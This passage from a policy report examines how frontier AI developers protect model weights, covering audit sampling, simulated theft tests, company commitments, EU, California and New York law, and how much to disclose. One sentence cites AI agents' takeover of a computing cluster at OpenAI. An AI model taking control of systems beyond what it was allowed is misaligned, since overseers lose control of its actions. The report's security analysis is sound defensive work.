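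| Improper grants among 500 | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 150 misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3% |
| 5 | 77% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 70% |

One improper access grant is enough to lose a model, so the last row is the relevant one for weights. For many other purposes, a few missed cases don't matter. A company's accounts are still roughly right if 1 percent of its invoices lack a signature.

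A sample of access grants from across the company may include none that give access to the weights. If 12 of the 500 grants do, the chance that a sample of 25 misses all of them is 54 percent. The auditor should test all 12 and sample only from the rest. This takes less work than raising the sample to 150 and tells the auditor much more about access to the weights.

Collecting evidence continuously avoids the sampling problem because a program examines all 500 grants every day. But it has the same limits as configuration scanners, and the company chooses which accounts to connect. An outside auditor should compare the connected accounts with the company's bills from its cloud providers, since charges for a forgotten research account would still appear there.

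#### What an attempted theft proves

In a simulated theft, the developer hires a team to try to steal a dummy file the size of the model. The team may start from the internet, from an ordinary employee's laptop or with a researcher's credentials. Starting with a researcher's credentials is the best test for SL3, because that level has to stop insiders.

If the team succeeds, the developer has learned about a real path that no checklist revealed. A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose that five independent teams all fail. If the true chance of success for such a team were 45 percent, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20:

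0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

Five failed attempts therefore can't rule out a chance of success that most developers would find alarming. Teams from the same industry may also try the same methods, so the five attempts are probably not fully independent.

The budget also limits how closely a test can match a real attack. Two testers working for three weeks provide six person-weeks. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten experienced professionals for several months, and four months of their work would be about 170 person-weeks, nearly 30 times as much. The test contract also usually forbids bribes and threats. A developer can make up part of the difference by giving the testers documents and access that a real attacker would need months to obtain.

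If the testers get the dummy file out and the developer repairs only the path they used, it learns little from an expensive test. It should also check which other paths depend on the same weakness and have the team try again.

### What developers promise

The commitments in this table come from policies that the companies published in 2024 and 2025. Companies revise them often.

| Developer | Commitment on weights | Attackers excluded or not specified |
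|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "ASL-3" standard, for models with certain dangerous abilities, should protect against most attackers | States and sophisticated insiders, according to its May 2025 report |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard of security for models with high-risk abilities | No RAND level named |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities | States, wherever the recommended level is SL2 or SL3 |
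| Meta | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts and protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | No class of attacker named |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker | States, by implication |

Anthropic's standard called for physical security, encryption, access management and minimal access to the weights. It also called for a sampling-based audit of the controls and independent tests by expert attackers. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

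Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to using a common standard because it refers to RAND's security levels. According to an undated assessment by AI Lab Watch, a website critical of AI companies' safety practices, the framework recommends roughly SL4 once AI research and development can proceed largely without people, and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable systems. AI Lab Watch objects that these levels are only recommendations and that Google DeepMind gives no details or means of holding it to account. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company will reach the recommended level by the time a model needs it.

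*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest independent scoring of these policies. It scores the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

The scoring counts protection against theft under risk treatment, which also includes safeguards against misuse. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, both in risk treatment and overall, so developers could improve their policies a great deal by copying one another.

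The developers also scored poorly on internal checks. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. Protecting weights requires someone who can tell researchers and sales staff that a model can't go to a new data centre yet.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34 percent for what its documents say, not for how secure its storage is. They warn that a document may not reflect what a company does. A company may have good security that it doesn't mention, or may fail to keep a written promise. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and their judgements are partly subjective. Their review does show that an outsider could hold a company to very little, because most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, and some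 weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

There is little public evidence that outsiders have tested these promises. The METR and Redwood Research review of OpenAI's agents did not cover the company's safeguards, and Anthropic has published no test of its egress controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, argues that security lags behind the abilities of the most advanced ones and warns of a race to the bottom on security standards. The agents' takeover of a cluster at OpenAI in July supports the claim that security is lagging.

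### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and for their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify what is adequate. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, requires them to submit a risk management framework to the EU's AI Office.

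Under the Code, each signatory states a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop and must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It then adopts measures to meet that goal. For unreleased weights, the Code lists measures such as access controls, encryption and a register of every place the weights are stored, but a company may use alternatives that achieve the same result. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

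The goal covers attackers similar to those in SL3. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download, such as the complaint-sorting model described earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has the duty under the Act, but has to show compliance in some other way.

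Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The framework must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Developers may remove details from the public version to protect their security.

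Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the $1 million limit.

The California approach gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, unless customers or officials demand something precise. A company that promises to hold weights in no more than five places violates its framework when it adds a sixth, but it would run much less risk of a violation if it promised only "appropriate" protection. A standard such as RAND's could help, because a framework that cited it would leave less room for argument.

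Under SB 53's reporting rule, unauthorised access to or theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovers that someone has secretly copied its best model may therefore have no duty under this rule to tell the state, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much of the Californian law. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

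Federal rules on audits are still proposals. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The Institute for Progress recommends that defence, intelligence and standards bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Such a test would answer an objection to many standards, that nobody has run a frontier model under them.

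#### Who should do the checking

RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines third-party evaluation broadly enough to include evaluations of a model developer's security, as long as the evaluator is a separate organisation. A separate evaluator may not be independent, however, since an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

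The government could assess developers instead of private firms. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on a proposal to build a new market of private assessors, argues that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a government assessment would be limited by the agency's staff and tools. Government testers may know how foreign states attack, which would help them assess the security of weights. But they would have to examine every developer's most sensitive systems, and their findings would also be a target for attackers.

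### Checklists or tested results

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do, such as keep the master key in a separate account. An outcome-based rule specifies the result the company must achieve, such as preventing ten professionals with $1 million from stealing the model within six months. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US systems of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, for lessons that could apply to AI.

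Prescriptive rules are easy to check and give small companies a starting point, but they go out of date. A rule from 2024 might require security updates within 30 days, which is too slow now that AI can turn a flaw into a working attack within a day. A company can also follow every rule and still have a way in for attackers that none of the rules covers.

Outcome-based rules avoid this problem but are harder to enforce. A regulator can't wait for a theft to find out whether a company complied, so it needs realistic tests. Five failed attempts by testers are weaker evidence of security than they seem, and a developer can dispute a successful attempt by arguing that the testers had unrealistic help.

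Mitch and colleagues found that these systems work less well when leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. For high-risk AI developers, they outline a government-enforced option that combines prescriptive and outcome-based rules. It would include inspections, protected whistleblower reporting and independent government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). They compare it with three milder options.

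| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for sales to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about systems that don't exist yet. The case studies can show what happened in a chemical plant, but a plant, unlike model weights, can't be copied over a network. Mitch and colleagues also acknowledge that strict rules could slow innovation and keep out small firms, and they say the right choice depends on how dangerous someone believes frontier AI to be. An industry scheme may follow practical needs more closely than a government one, but its members can also agree on rules they already meet.

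It seems best to protect weights with both a list of required controls and tests in which people try to steal them. RAND's 262 controls could serve as the minimum, and the tests would then show what the list misses. The tests should count for more as the model becomes more dangerous. A company doesn't need a government team to test its data centre if criminals can get a comparable model for free.

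### How much to make public

A thief could use a full audit report to learn which systems are weak, which alarms exist and perhaps how long the security team takes to respond. But if a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether its security is as good as it claims.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest that developers can leave security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors and other suitable parties can see the weaknesses. This works only if readers have some reason to trust the auditors, so the developer should at least name them and publish the scope of their work.

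There is a similar dispute over the US government's plan to examine frontier models before their release, which the White House intends to keep secret. De Mooy responds by citing export controls. For decades, the government published the technical limits that triggered an export review, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends more secrecy because an early look at what models can do may help the government in cyber attack and defence. That argument is weaker for the storage of weights. The public doesn't need to know how to get past a developer's firewall, but it has an interest in knowing whether anyone has tested it.

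Several facts would help outsiders without giving much to a thief:

- the security level the developer claims, and the attackers it does not claim to stop
- how many complete copies exist, and how many of them the auditors examined
- who last tried to steal a dummy model, from which starting point and for how long
- how many serious findings remain open after 90 days

The exact egress limit should stay private, because a thief who knew it could keep transfers just below it. An auditor who has tested the limit could still publish the minimum time needed to remove the weights, such as "at least six months for a copy compressed tenfold". Customers could then compare developers, and a regulator could hold each developer to its published figure.
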